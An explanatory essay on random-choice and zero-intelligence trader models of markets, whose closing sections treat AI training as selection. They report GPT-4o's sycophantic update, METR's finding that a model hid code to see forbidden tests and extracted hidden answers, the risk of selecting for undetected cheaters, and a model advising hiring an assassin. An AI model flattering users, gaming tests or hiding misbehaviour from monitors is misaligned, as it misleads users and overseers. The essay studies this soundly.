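Suppose each of several thousand shoppers has $100 to divide between apples and everything else. In Becker's model of random choice, as Moscati and Tubaro (2011) describe it in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, a shopper is equally likely to pick any combination that uses up the budget. If apples cost $1, each shopper buys between 0 and 100, and the average is about 50. If the price rises to $2, nobody can buy more than 50. Some shoppers happen to buy more apples than before, but with thousands of shoppers the average is almost certain to fall, to about 25.

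Part of the fall occurs because the higher price makes shoppers poorer. Someone who used to buy 50 apples and $50 worth of other things would need $150 to do so at the new price. If every shopper receives the extra $50, each can buy up to 75 apples and the average is 37.5, still below 50. According to Peck (2004), Becker's result concerned compensated demand of this kind.

Becker also considered shoppers who try to keep buying what they bought before. With $150, a shopper who used to buy 80 apples and $20 worth of other things can no longer afford both. If she still spends $20 on other things, she can buy only 65 apples. Shoppers who bought 50 apples or fewer can still afford the same purchases. If they keep making them, and everyone else cuts back on apples as she does, the average falls to about 44 apples.

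These results help the as-if model but also weaken one argument for it. Becker's random shoppers spend half their money on apples on average, whatever the price. A maximizer whose utility was the number of apples multiplied by the amount of other goods would also spend half. An economist who assumed such maximizers would therefore predict average purchases perfectly. But that success would not be evidence that anyone maximizes, because random shoppers with the same budget would buy the same amounts on average.

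The budget explains only the direction in which purchases move when a price changes. Under random choice, doubling a price always halves average purchases if incomes stay the same, whether the good is salt or foreign travel. But people buy nearly as much salt after its price doubles, and an economist has to know something about what they want to predict that. Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that used Becker's random shoppers as an alternative to the maximizing model.

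The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality. As Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner pointed out that Becker assumed shoppers take prices as given. This is reasonable in a supermarket, but somebody has to set the prices. A model of how shoppers respond to prices doesn't explain how buyers and sellers arrive at them.

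### How people trade in a laboratory

Vernon Smith had begun studying that problem in 1955, with students as traders. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith 1962), he gave each buyer a card with the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good and each seller a card with the least she could accept. In the first market, the limits of the eleven buyers ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, as did those of the eleven sellers. The equilibrium was six trades at $2, but no student could have calculated it, because each saw only one card.

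Smith then ran a double auction by voice. When a buyer and a seller agreed on a price, they left the market until the next period, which began five or ten minutes later with the same cards. Smith pointed out that supply and demand only set limits on what could happen. For example, the buyer with $3.25 could have traded with the seller whose cost was $3.25, the buyer with $3.00 with the seller at $3.00, and so on, which would have produced eleven trades and no profit for anyone.

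The students traded between five and seven units in each of the five periods, at prices between $1.70 and $2.25. Smith measured how close prices came to equilibrium by calculating their standard deviation around the equilibrium price as a percentage of that price. The table gives this figure for several of his markets.

| Market | Equilibrium price | Average price, first and last period | Deviation, first and last period |
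|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven buyers and eleven sellers | $2.00 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% |
| Graduate class in economic theory | $3.125 | $3.12, $3.12 | 2.0%, 0.6% |
| No seller's cost above $4 | $10.75 | $5.29, $10.90 | 53.8%, 9.4% |
| Every seller's cost $3.10 | $3.10 | $3.53, $3.32 | 19.1%, 7.6% |
| Only sellers may quote prices | $2.25 | $2.50, $2.12 | 19.0%, 7.0% |

The third market is the most impressive, because prices started at about half the equilibrium and reached it within four periods. In the fourth market, prices stayed about 20 cents above equilibrium, even after Smith reduced demand, because sellers refused to trade at zero profit. When he later ran the same design with real money and paid each trader five cents for making a deal, every trade in the third period took place at exactly $3.10.

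In the last market, buyers could accept or refuse sellers' offers but could not bid. Buyers who paid high prices in the first period saw others pay much less a few minutes later, and they refused high offers from then on. Prices stayed below equilibrium and drifted further from it until Smith let buyers bid again. He had expected that letting only sellers quote prices would favor the sellers.

In an earlier experiment in 1948, the economist Edward Chamberlin let people wander around a room and haggle in pairs. According to *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat, 2021), prices were volatile and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. Smith's traders heard every quote and could try again the next period. Smith wrote that he could imagine a market approaching equilibrium only if traders had some way to learn from experience.

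### Programs that bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, many people blamed computer programs that traded automatically. Shyam Sunder doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. As Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality*, his students first traded with each other by keyboard in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Prices soon settled in the low eighties, where the equilibrium range was $82 to $86. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs' prices started near $100 and also reached the equilibrium range, but they kept fluctuating much more than the students' prices had.

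The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between the cost of the unit and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the unit's value. The program had no memory and did not try to increase its profit. It only avoided proposing prices at which it would lose money. Gode and Sunder called such programs zero-intelligence traders.

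When all twelve traders used this program, prices varied more than in either of the earlier markets but still ended up near equilibrium. The programs achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder were so surprised that they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many, but correcting them didn't change the result.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared human traders with two kinds of programs that traded at random. The constrained programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost, while the unconstrained programs had no such limit. Banning losses was enough to raise efficiency close to 100 percent. It also accounted for much of the difference between the scattered prices of the unconstrained programs and the steadier prices of people. Gode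 and Sunder concluded that a double auction is efficient largely because of its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

### Why random bids go to the right traders

In the six-trader market described earlier, buyers had values of 10, 7 and 4, and sellers had costs of 2, 5 and 8. If programs bid and ask at random without regard to their values and costs, any buyer will eventually agree with any seller, and all six will trade. The surplus is then 6 out of a possible 10, no matter who trades with whom. If the third seller's cost were 15 instead of 8, the surplus would be −1, and the traders as a group would be worse off than if no one had traded.

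The ban on losses rules out several of these trades. The buyer with a value of 4 can deal only with the seller whose cost is 2, and the seller with a cost of 8 can deal only with the buyer whose value is 10. The damaging combination of three trades is still possible but now requires a series of unlucky pairings. If every mutually profitable pair were equally likely to trade next, the average surplus would be 7.8.

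The auction's rules make the unlucky pairings even rarer. Suppose in each round, every remaining buyer bids at random between 0 and their value, and every seller asks at random between their cost and 12. The highest bidder and the lowest asker trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and otherwise everyone quotes again. The buyer with a value of 4 has the highest of the first three bids only 8 percent of the time, and even then he needs an ask of 4 or less. The first trade includes him or the seller with a cost of 8 only about 3 percent of the time.

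| Who trades | Average surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at any price | 6 | 60% |
| Pairs who can both gain, in random order | 7.8 | 78% |
| The highest random bid and the lowest random ask | 9.7 | 97% |

In the last case, the traders achieve the full surplus of 10 about 92 percent of the time, although no program searches for the best partner. Buyers who value the good more can bid higher, so high bids tend to come from the buyers who should get the good. Low asks similarly tend to come from the sellers who should supply it.

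Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, worked out how much different rules contribute to efficiency. Sunder's later account of the argument divides lost surplus into losses from bad trades, good trades that never happen, and the wrong people trading. The ban on trading at a loss eliminates bad trades, and repeated bidding prevents most of the missed ones. If a buyer has a value of 1 and a seller has a cost of 0, a random bid will match or exceed a random ask half the time, so an auction that ends after one round has an expected efficiency of 50 percent. The chance that they have traded rises to 75 percent after two rounds and 97 percent after five.

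The third kind of loss is limited by a trade-off between its likelihood and its size. Suppose one buyer values a single free unit at 1, and many other buyers each value it at v, which is less than 1. If the unit goes to a random buyer, one of the others will almost certainly get it, and efficiency can be close to zero. If it goes to the highest bidder, the best bid from the others will be almost exactly v, so the high-value buyer, bidding at random between 0 and 1, is outbid with probability v. The loss is then 1 − v, so the expected loss is v(1 − v), which never exceeds a quarter.

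The expected loss is 9 percent when the crowd values the unit at 0.1, because the wrong buyer rarely wins. It is also 9 percent at 0.9, where the wrong buyer usually wins but little value is lost. Efficiency is lowest, at 75 percent, when the crowd values the unit at 0.5. Letting sellers quote prices as well raises this minimum to 81 percent, because the wrong buyer can then win only if the seller's ask is also low. Both minimums are well below the 99 percent efficiency in Sunder's classroom because they describe unfavorable cases.

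Other market rules matter for the same reason. If the unit goes to whoever bids first, one of the n low-value buyers gets it with probability n/(n + 1), the same as if there were no market. Collecting bids for a while and then choosing the best gives the high-value buyer a better chance, but prices then respond more slowly to news. Showing everyone the current quotes also helps, because the high-value buyer can then outbid the others sooner.

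Resale would remove the problem. Suppose all six traders have made deals and the surplus is 6. If the buyer with a value of 4 sells his unit for 6 to the seller with a cost of 8, she can deliver it to her own customer instead of making one, and the surplus rises to 10. The economists Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter proved in 1975 that random proposals that leave no one worse off eventually exhaust the gains from trade. But resale takes time and money, and people often want to consume what they buy, so Gode and Sunder did not allow it.

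Replacing the random programs with ideal traders would not necessarily make the market more efficient. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It concerns a self-interested buyer and seller who each know only their own valuation and may or may not have anything to gain from trading. No set of rules can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider subsidizes them or someone is forced to take part.

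In the best-known example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost can each be anything from 0 to 1, and if the two agree to trade, they split the difference between their quotes. To get a better price, the buyer has a reason to quote below the value and the seller has a reason to quote above the cost. As a result, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25, and they lose about 16 percent of the possible gains. Two programs that quoted at random, but never at a loss, would eventually complete every worthwhile trade if they could keep quoting without penalty.

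### Who enforces the ban on losses

Gjerstad and Shachat show that the ban on losses can't be a budget constraint imposed by the market, as Gode and Sunder presented it. It is a fact about the traders, who know their own values and refuse to trade at a loss. A market can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But if she values a good at 10 and has 50, nothing in the rules of an auction stops her from bidding 20. To prevent this, the organizers would have to find out what the good was worth to her and confiscate any money she had beyond that amount.

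The difference is clearer when a buyer wants more than one unit. Suppose she values the first at 10 and the second at 4. A total budget of 14 would still let her bid 12 for the first, so the program needs a separate limit for each unit, and only the buyer knows what those limits should be. Smith's experiments also had this constraint, but he imposed it by telling students not to trade at a loss.

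This criticism is right. The unconstrained programs traded under the same auction rules and did much worse, so the rules alone are not enough to make trading efficient. Tubaro, in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, likewise argues that the constrained programs are more rational than economists had believed. They accept only trades that leave them better off. Their random bids even follow the law of demand, because a program that bids anywhere between 0 and 10 will offer at least 3 about 70 percent of the time, but at least 8 only 20 percent of the time. Tubaro adds that the programs would need more skills in a market less simplified than Gode and Sunder's.

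Refusing a loss is far easier than maximizing profit. A maximizer has to estimate what others will accept and weigh a better price against the risk of losing the deal, while a trader who refuses losses only has to compare the price with their own cost or valuation. Sunder now says he assumes traders have the judgment to avoid losses, and he considers this condition so weak that it is almost the same as a budget constraint. Over a long enough period, a budget constraint does prevent continued losses, since a firm that keeps selling below cost will run out of money.

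The requirement to avoid losses is much harder to meet when traders don't know what the good is worth to them. A baker knows what a sack of flour will earn, but someone buying shares in a new company can't tell which prices would mean a loss. Sunder cites experiments with simulated asset markets in which he and Karim Jamal had programs estimate uncertain values with rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. Prices still converged to the equilibrium predicted for traders who use Bayes' rule.

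### Why the prices do not converge

A market can be efficient even when prices are not at equilibrium, as in the earlier example with six traders. In 1997, the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that this can happen with zero-intelligence traders when supply and demand are not symmetric. The average price can then differ substantially from equilibrium, by an amount that follows from the probabilities of the random quotes.

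Suppose four sellers each have a cost of 2, while the three buyers still have values of 10, 7 and 4. The equilibrium price is 2, because one seller will be left over and has reason to undercut any higher price. Random programs that refuse losses will trade all three units, for an efficiency of 100 percent. But they ask prices anywhere above 2, so almost every trade is above the equilibrium price, however many periods the market runs. Smith's market where every seller had a cost of $3.10 was of this type, and the students he paid learned to trade at exactly $3.10.

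Gode and Sunder said that prices converge because later trades within each period tend to be closer to equilibrium than earlier ones. Gjerstad and Shachat think this is too loose a use of "converge". They imagine a grain exchange where the first three contracts of the day sell for $624, $371 and $736, the last sells for $514, which happens to be near equilibrium, and something similar occurs every day. Nobody would say that prices in such a market had converged. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices within a typical period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people.

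*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) explains why prices seem to converge even when traders act at random. In one of its markets, the most eager buyer has a value of 140 and the most eager seller has a cost of 30, so they can trade at any price between the two. They are also the most likely to trade early, which leaves buyers with lower values and sellers with higher costs. If people trade in order of eagerness, the sixth and last trade must be between 55 and 65, and the equilibrium is between 55 and 60. Prices therefore get closer to equilibrium as traders leave the market, and the process starts again in the next period.

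Brewer and colleagues then removed this effect. Whenever one of their 16 participants used a buying or selling opportunity, the computer immediately passed it on to someone else, so supply and demand never shrank. The participants, students at the California Institute of Technology, did not know this and traded continuously for two to three hours. The table compares the first part of one session with a simulation of random programs under the same conditions.

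| Traders | Average price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People, first 100 trades | 81.2 | 9.2 |
| People, last 93 trades | 63.4 | 2.5 |
| Random programs, 1.56 million trades | 78.3 | 26.0 |

The students' prices settled, unlike the programs' prices. When the experimenters changed the values and costs without announcing it, the students' prices moved toward the new equilibrium. People therefore contribute something to convergence that the random programs lack, although the experiment doesn't identify what.

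The students' prices were also higher than the ideal model predicted. They stabilized at about 63, somewhat above the predicted range of 55 to 60, and at about 76 in another session with the same predicted range but more eager buyers. The likely reason is that people use a very profitable opportunity at once, so it reappears more often than a poor one that nobody wants. Brewer and colleagues matched the prices much more closely by counting each opportunity as many times as it appeared. The adjusted model also came close to the random programs' average price, giving 80 against an actual 78.3. But these counts are available only after the market closes, so the adjusted model explains the prices without having predicted them.

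Traders don't need to be very sophisticated for prices to converge. Gjerstad and Shachat report simulations with programs that use past quotes to estimate how likely others are to accept each price, then choose the price with the highest expected gain. The standard deviation of prices was 1.74, almost the same as for human traders. These programs have no information about their rivals' strategies, but they do learn and maximize. Price convergence therefore requires some of the individual rationality that Gode and Sunder seemed to have made unnecessary.

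### A rule that gives traders a second chance

Even the efficiency result depends on a detail that Gode and Sunder mentioned as a simplification. Their software deleted all outstanding quotes after every trade. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) tested the effect of this rule by simulating markets of 200 random traders who never traded at a loss. Average efficiency was 91 percent with the deletions and 50 percent when quotes remained in place until someone accepted them. All 500 markets with deletions were more efficient than any of the 500 without them.

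Deleting a quote lets the trader who made it quote again. A buyer who values the good at 0.9 may happen to bid 0.1, and if she never bids again, she will probably miss a trade that she should have made. Gode and Sunder found this loss in auctions that end after one round. LiCalzi and colleagues found that a market has to delete some quotes to be efficient, but it doesn't need to delete every quote after every trade.

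Gode and Sunder's software cancels all outstanding orders after each trade, so its random traders keep making new bids. Real exchanges leave the other orders in place, and a trader whose bid is too low has to notice that nobody is accepting it and raise it. This difference may help explain the waste in the Texas electricity auction, where a firm that asked too much had no second chance to sell in that hour.

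Sunder reports that when markets are linked and traders can hold inventories between one market and the next, market discipline weakens and efficiency declines.

If market selection operates at all, we should also expect to find few random traders in a real market. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, took markets in which every trader used the best available version of zero-intelligence bidding, and found strategies that earned more by using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Cliff had already designed simple programs that adjust their prices as they trade, and Cliff's *ZIP60* cites experiments in which these programs outperformed people in mixed markets. A market made up entirely of random traders captures nearly all of the possible gains from trade, but a trader who learns can take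 a larger share of them.

### What defenders can still claim

The experiments support the aggregate claim more strongly for efficiency than for prices. In a double auction where traders know their own values, refuse losses and can quote repeatedly, a model of ideal agents will correctly predict that nearly all gains from trade are realized, even if the traders have no other skill. The prediction doesn't require traders to be ideal, or selection to remove those who are not.

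Aldridge draws the common lesson that "market structure, not trader sophistication, does most of the work". This is fair for efficiency, provided traders protect themselves from losses, but too strong for prices. In the same auction, people who trade repeatedly under stable conditions usually bring prices close to equilibrium, but random programs do not.

Sunder's own position is modest enough that most of the criticism doesn't undermine it. He says he assumed simple behavior to make markets easier to analyze, not to dispute that people maximize. He suggests modeling the early part of a market as random trading and its end point as competitive equilibrium. An economist following this approach would expect almost any price for the first trade in one of Smith's markets, but would predict the price an hour later with some confidence.

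### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

All these markets were small and artificial, and the experimenters knew every trader's value. On a stock exchange, nobody knows the values, so economists can't calculate efficiency, but they can see the orders. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) used data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which traders place orders at random.

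The model uses how often traders place and cancel orders to predict features of the market such as the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask. It treats the timing and price of each order as random. For example, the spread widens when impatient traders often buy immediately at the best available price, because they use up the waiting orders, and it narrows when patient traders place many new ones.

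Across 11 stocks, the model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the spread and 76 percent of the variation in how fast prices fluctuated, although Farmer and colleagues fitted only one number to the data. This is the strongest success of zero-intelligence models outside the laboratory. It shows that how an exchange processes orders can largely determine some features of its prices, even though many traders are professionals with elaborate strategies.

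Strategy still matters on an exchange. The model takes order arrival rates from the data, and those rates depend on what traders are trying to do. If traders became nervous and canceled most of their orders, the model could predict how much the spread would widen, but not that they would become nervous. It also doesn't predict whether a share is worth its price or who will make money. The model's success supports the view that market rules shape prices, but not that traders behave like ideal agents, because it doesn't assume that anyone maximizes.

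### When the setting leaves little choice

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued more generally that rational-choice models explain behavior best where the setting severely limits what people can do and still succeed. On their account, the theory of the firm is more successful than the theory of the consumer. A firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down or close, while a shopper can buy what she likes within her budget and risk only a bad purchase. Similarly, a political party that wants to win elections has fewer choices than a voter. The constraints are the main explanation for what the firm and the party do, so economists can use the model without claiming to describe anyone's thoughts.

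The evidence on random shoppers and traders suggests that the ideal model predicts behavior more accurately when more constraints apply. Becker's shoppers are constrained only by a budget, and the model correctly predicts the direction of their response to price changes but not its size. Traders in a double auction must also offer better terms than their competitors, and the model predicts their efficiency to within a few percent.

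The argument applies less well to firms. The Texas generators and the retail chains with uniform prices also faced competition, but they could give up millions of dollars a year and stay in business. To use Satz and Ferejohn's idea for prediction, an economist has to measure how tightly a setting limits choices before looking at the behavior. Otherwise the economist may call a setting constrained just because the model worked there.

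## Training and user choice as selection on AI systems

AI developers often decide how to score a system's behavior before that behavior exists. They train the system against that score and then decide whether to release it. We can therefore ask the same questions about AI that Winter asked about firms: what varies, what lasts, what is rewarded, and how long the environment stays the same. The answers differ between training, which changes a single system, and the later choices by which developers and users spread some finished systems and retire others.

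### How training resembles selection

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. Its parameters, which are billions of numbers, determine what it is likely to write. Developers first adjust them until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, then trains the model on examples of ideal answers and uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

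The responses compete much as Anna and Ben did in the coin market. In a simple version of the procedure, each round multiplies the odds of one response against another by a factor that depends on the difference in their scores. If a candid answer and a flattering one start equally likely, and each round multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by 1.1, the odds reach about 117 to 1 after 50 rounds.

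Three of Winter's conditions hold in training because the developer builds them in. The parameters keep each adjustment, so the results of one round affect all later ones. A higher score always leads to more of the behavior, whereas a profitable firm may not grow. The developer can also keep the tasks and scoring the same for the whole run.

Winter's remaining condition, that someone already uses a rule close to the best one, is less certain to hold. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes produces. If a clever solution appears once in a million attempts and training includes 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing. The algorithm also moves in small steps, like Alchian's grasshopper, so it may settle on a good method and miss a better one.

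### How developers and users keep or drop systems

After training, the variation is between whole systems. Developers compare several candidates, and customers compare rival companies' products. OpenAI tests each candidate on sets of questions, has experts try it, and then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The survival condition, meaning what a system must achieve to be kept, copied or expanded, is therefore a mixture of test scores, user ratings and sales. Much of it is relative, because companies and customers choose the best system on offer.

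A developer can copy every parameter of a model exactly, unlike a manager who imitates a rival. The copies may still behave differently if they receive different instructions or tools. An AI system can also spread faster than a firm can grow. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, so a new default personality could reach a vast number of people within days. Exact copying also makes mistakes easier to undo. When OpenAI withdrew an update that April, it took about a day to restore the previous version.

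However, the setting changes very fast. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher estimated score as a change of leader, even within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen some leads.

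Selection by users may have little effect in seven weeks. Suppose the best system has a tenth of all users, and its user base grows by 5 percent a week relative to the others. After seven weeks its share is 13.5 percent, and by then a different system is the best. Customers can switch faster, sometimes in minutes, but contracts and software built around one model slow them down.

When developers build a new model, they carry over data, training methods and tests rather than copying the old model. These are closer to Nelson and Winter's routines than to genes. Over several years, the market therefore selects among developers more than among models, and there are far fewer leading developers than bakeries in a city. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds that the value of an AI agent may depend on which agents other people have bought. One type might work especially well with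 others of its type, while another might profit by exploiting the first. The survival condition would then change as a system spread, even if nobody released a new one.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discourage this behavior, but both training and the decision to release the update had favored it.

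During training, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was useful by itself, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, while users rate the flattering answer two points higher. If user ratings make up 30 percent of the total score, the candid answer leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. If they make up 40 percent, it trails by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and every round of training then strengthens flattery. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the shift is less extreme than repeated rounds would otherwise produce. OpenAI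 called its explanation an early assessment and thought other changes to the model may have contributed.

The tests before release did not correct the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the results of its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted well. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer, not whether the advice later turned out well. A flattering model does well in an A/B test for the same reason that it does well in training on user ratings, so the second round of selection gave little protection against errors in the first.

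An observer could have predicted the sycophancy by treating the model as an ideal maximizer of user ratings, but would have predicted wrongly by assuming that it maximized compliance with OpenAI's guidelines. AI is in one respect easier to predict than a firm, because the developer has a record of what it rewarded. But the score combined many weighted signals, and OpenAI itself did not foresee which behavior this mixture would reinforce.

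People can also overrule the score, whereas nobody in Alchian's example could move the gasoline after seeing which road the travelers took. OpenAI began the withdrawal after watching people use the new version for two days. It has since committed to blocking a launch over this kind of behavior even when A/B tests look good.

### A test result that depends on how to count cheating

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In these tests, METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed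 to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
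| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading systems, based on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

An ideal maximizer of the test score would cheat whenever exploiting a bug was easier than solving the task, while an ideal maximizer of what the test's designers wanted would never cheat. Assuming that the system maximizes something is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, just as it was not enough to predict the price in a market with two firms. Neither ideal fits the evidence perfectly. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, but a pure score maximizer would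 have no reason to respond to a change in wording that didn't affect its chances of a high score.

If developers retrain or drop the models they catch misbehaving, they also select for models that misbehave without being caught. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate models behave well, 30 cheat openly and 10 cheat in ways that monitoring misses. Dropping the open cheaters leaves 70 models, none of which cheats visibly, but the proportion of hidden cheaters rises from 10 to about 14 percent.

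METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since it might have learned to evade detection.

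### Whether avoiding waste makes a system a maximizer

Some researchers expect advanced AI to resemble an ideal agent regardless of what its developers reward. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system will lose resources for nothing unless it acts like an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent assigns a value to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. By contrast, a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, it has what it started with and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Omohundro and others concluded that a sufficiently advanced system would not have circular preferences like these.

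Like Friedman's, this argument holds that wasteful agents lose resources, so the agents that last must act like maximizers. It also has the same weakness, because it works only if the waste is large and common enough to affect which agents last. A system with circular preferences, for example, loses nothing if nobody offers it the whole series of swaps that would exploit those preferences.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection, that a system can avoid waste without being a maximizer. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility model only if they satisfy several conditions. One of these is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. An agent may violate completeness by having no preference between two very different options and still having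 none when one of them improves slightly, whereas an indifferent agent would choose the improved option.

Suppose a purchasing agent has no preference between a light laptop and one with a longer battery life, and a $10 difference in price doesn't change that. It could trade the light laptop for the other one, then pay $10 to trade back, ending up with the original laptop and less money. Thornley argues that the agent can avoid this money pump by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After trading away the light laptop, it would refuse to pay $10 to get it back. If the agent's strict preferences are consistent and it can foresee the trades on offer, this policy never requires it to act against those preferences.

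An observer who saw the agent accept the first trade and refuse the second could describe it as a maximizer that is indifferent between the laptops, but this description could lead to a wrong prediction. An indifferent maximizer would choose whichever laptop was discounted by $10, and this agent might not.

One critic replied that a short statement of any theorem leaves out some assumptions, and that the usual argument works if preferences are complete. The critic also gave a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump will not have circular preferences. Thornley responded that ruling out circular preferences falls well short of proving that the agent maximizes expected utility. I think Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, but the critic's point that avoiding waste does not give a system goals is more useful. Anyone who expects advanced AI to pursue goals needs a separate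 reason. Training may provide one, since developers reward systems for completing tasks, but then the prediction depends on what training rewards and not on a theorem about rationality.

### Why economists hesitate to treat AI as a textbook agent

Hadfield and Koh resist the conclusion that economists can reuse their standard models and just relabel the people in them as AI. They accept that developers build AI systems by optimization and that this seems to make the systems ideal subjects for economic models. They also cite experiments in which language models behaved consistently with expected-utility maximization.

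Their first reason is that the evidence is thin and goes out of date quickly. Other research challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences. Language models are also trained on economics textbooks, so a textbook answer to a question about risk may not show how a model would act when the same choice comes up during a long task. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter also cited tests, omitted from the later version, in which the best model of 2024 scored only 33 percent better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic settings. Old scores are poor evidence about current systems, which supports rechecking how well an economic model fits AI systems as they change.

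Their next reason is that small differences between AI agents and people can grow when many agents interact. An error that hardly matters in one agent's decisions can change the prices that every other agent responds to.

The last reason is that a system may learn to pursue something other than what its developer intended. A developer who writes a reward, much like an employer who writes a contract, cannot list everything that might happen. Hadfield and Koh write of AI systems that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. After that training, the model advised a user having trouble with a spouse to consider hiring an assassin, which it had not done before.

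This result shows one way that training differs from selection among firms. A workshop can profit from its pricing rule without changing its safety rules, but in a language model the same parameters contribute to many kinds of behavior, so rewarding one can change others that nobody scored.

Even if a system with an unintended goal is still a maximizer, a model that allows any goal doesn't predict anything until someone finds out what the goal is. This makes the last reason the strongest of the three. More experiments could resolve the first, and better models of interaction could resolve the second, but a more capable system can pursue an unintended goal just as consistently as the intended one.

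### Machines that build more machines

So far, people have decided which AI systems to copy. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI systems influence how many copies of themselves are produced. Profit-maximizing firms own machines, and the software in each machine divides its output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software.

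Suppose each machine produces three units of output, and efficient software allocates one to a replacement machine and two to consumer goods. A software error creates a machine that allocates 1.01 units to new machines and 1.99 to goods. If firms can't tell the two types apart, the faulty type multiplies 1 percent faster per period. Starting from one machine in a thousand, it makes up half of all machines after about 700 periods. Further errors can raise the share devoted to new machines further. The supply of electricity is fixed, so as machines multiply, each gets less power and produces less. In the end, all output goes to new machines, each machine produces just enough to replace itself, and human consumption falls to zero.

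Prices can eliminate machines that build too many other machines if buyers understand the software perfectly. The price of such a machine falls, firms have less reason to run it, and it eventually disappears. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is stable with perfect transparency. But if buyers have only imperfect signals, such as noisy measurements of a machine's output, the only stable outcome is the one with no human consumption, no matter how accurate the signals are.

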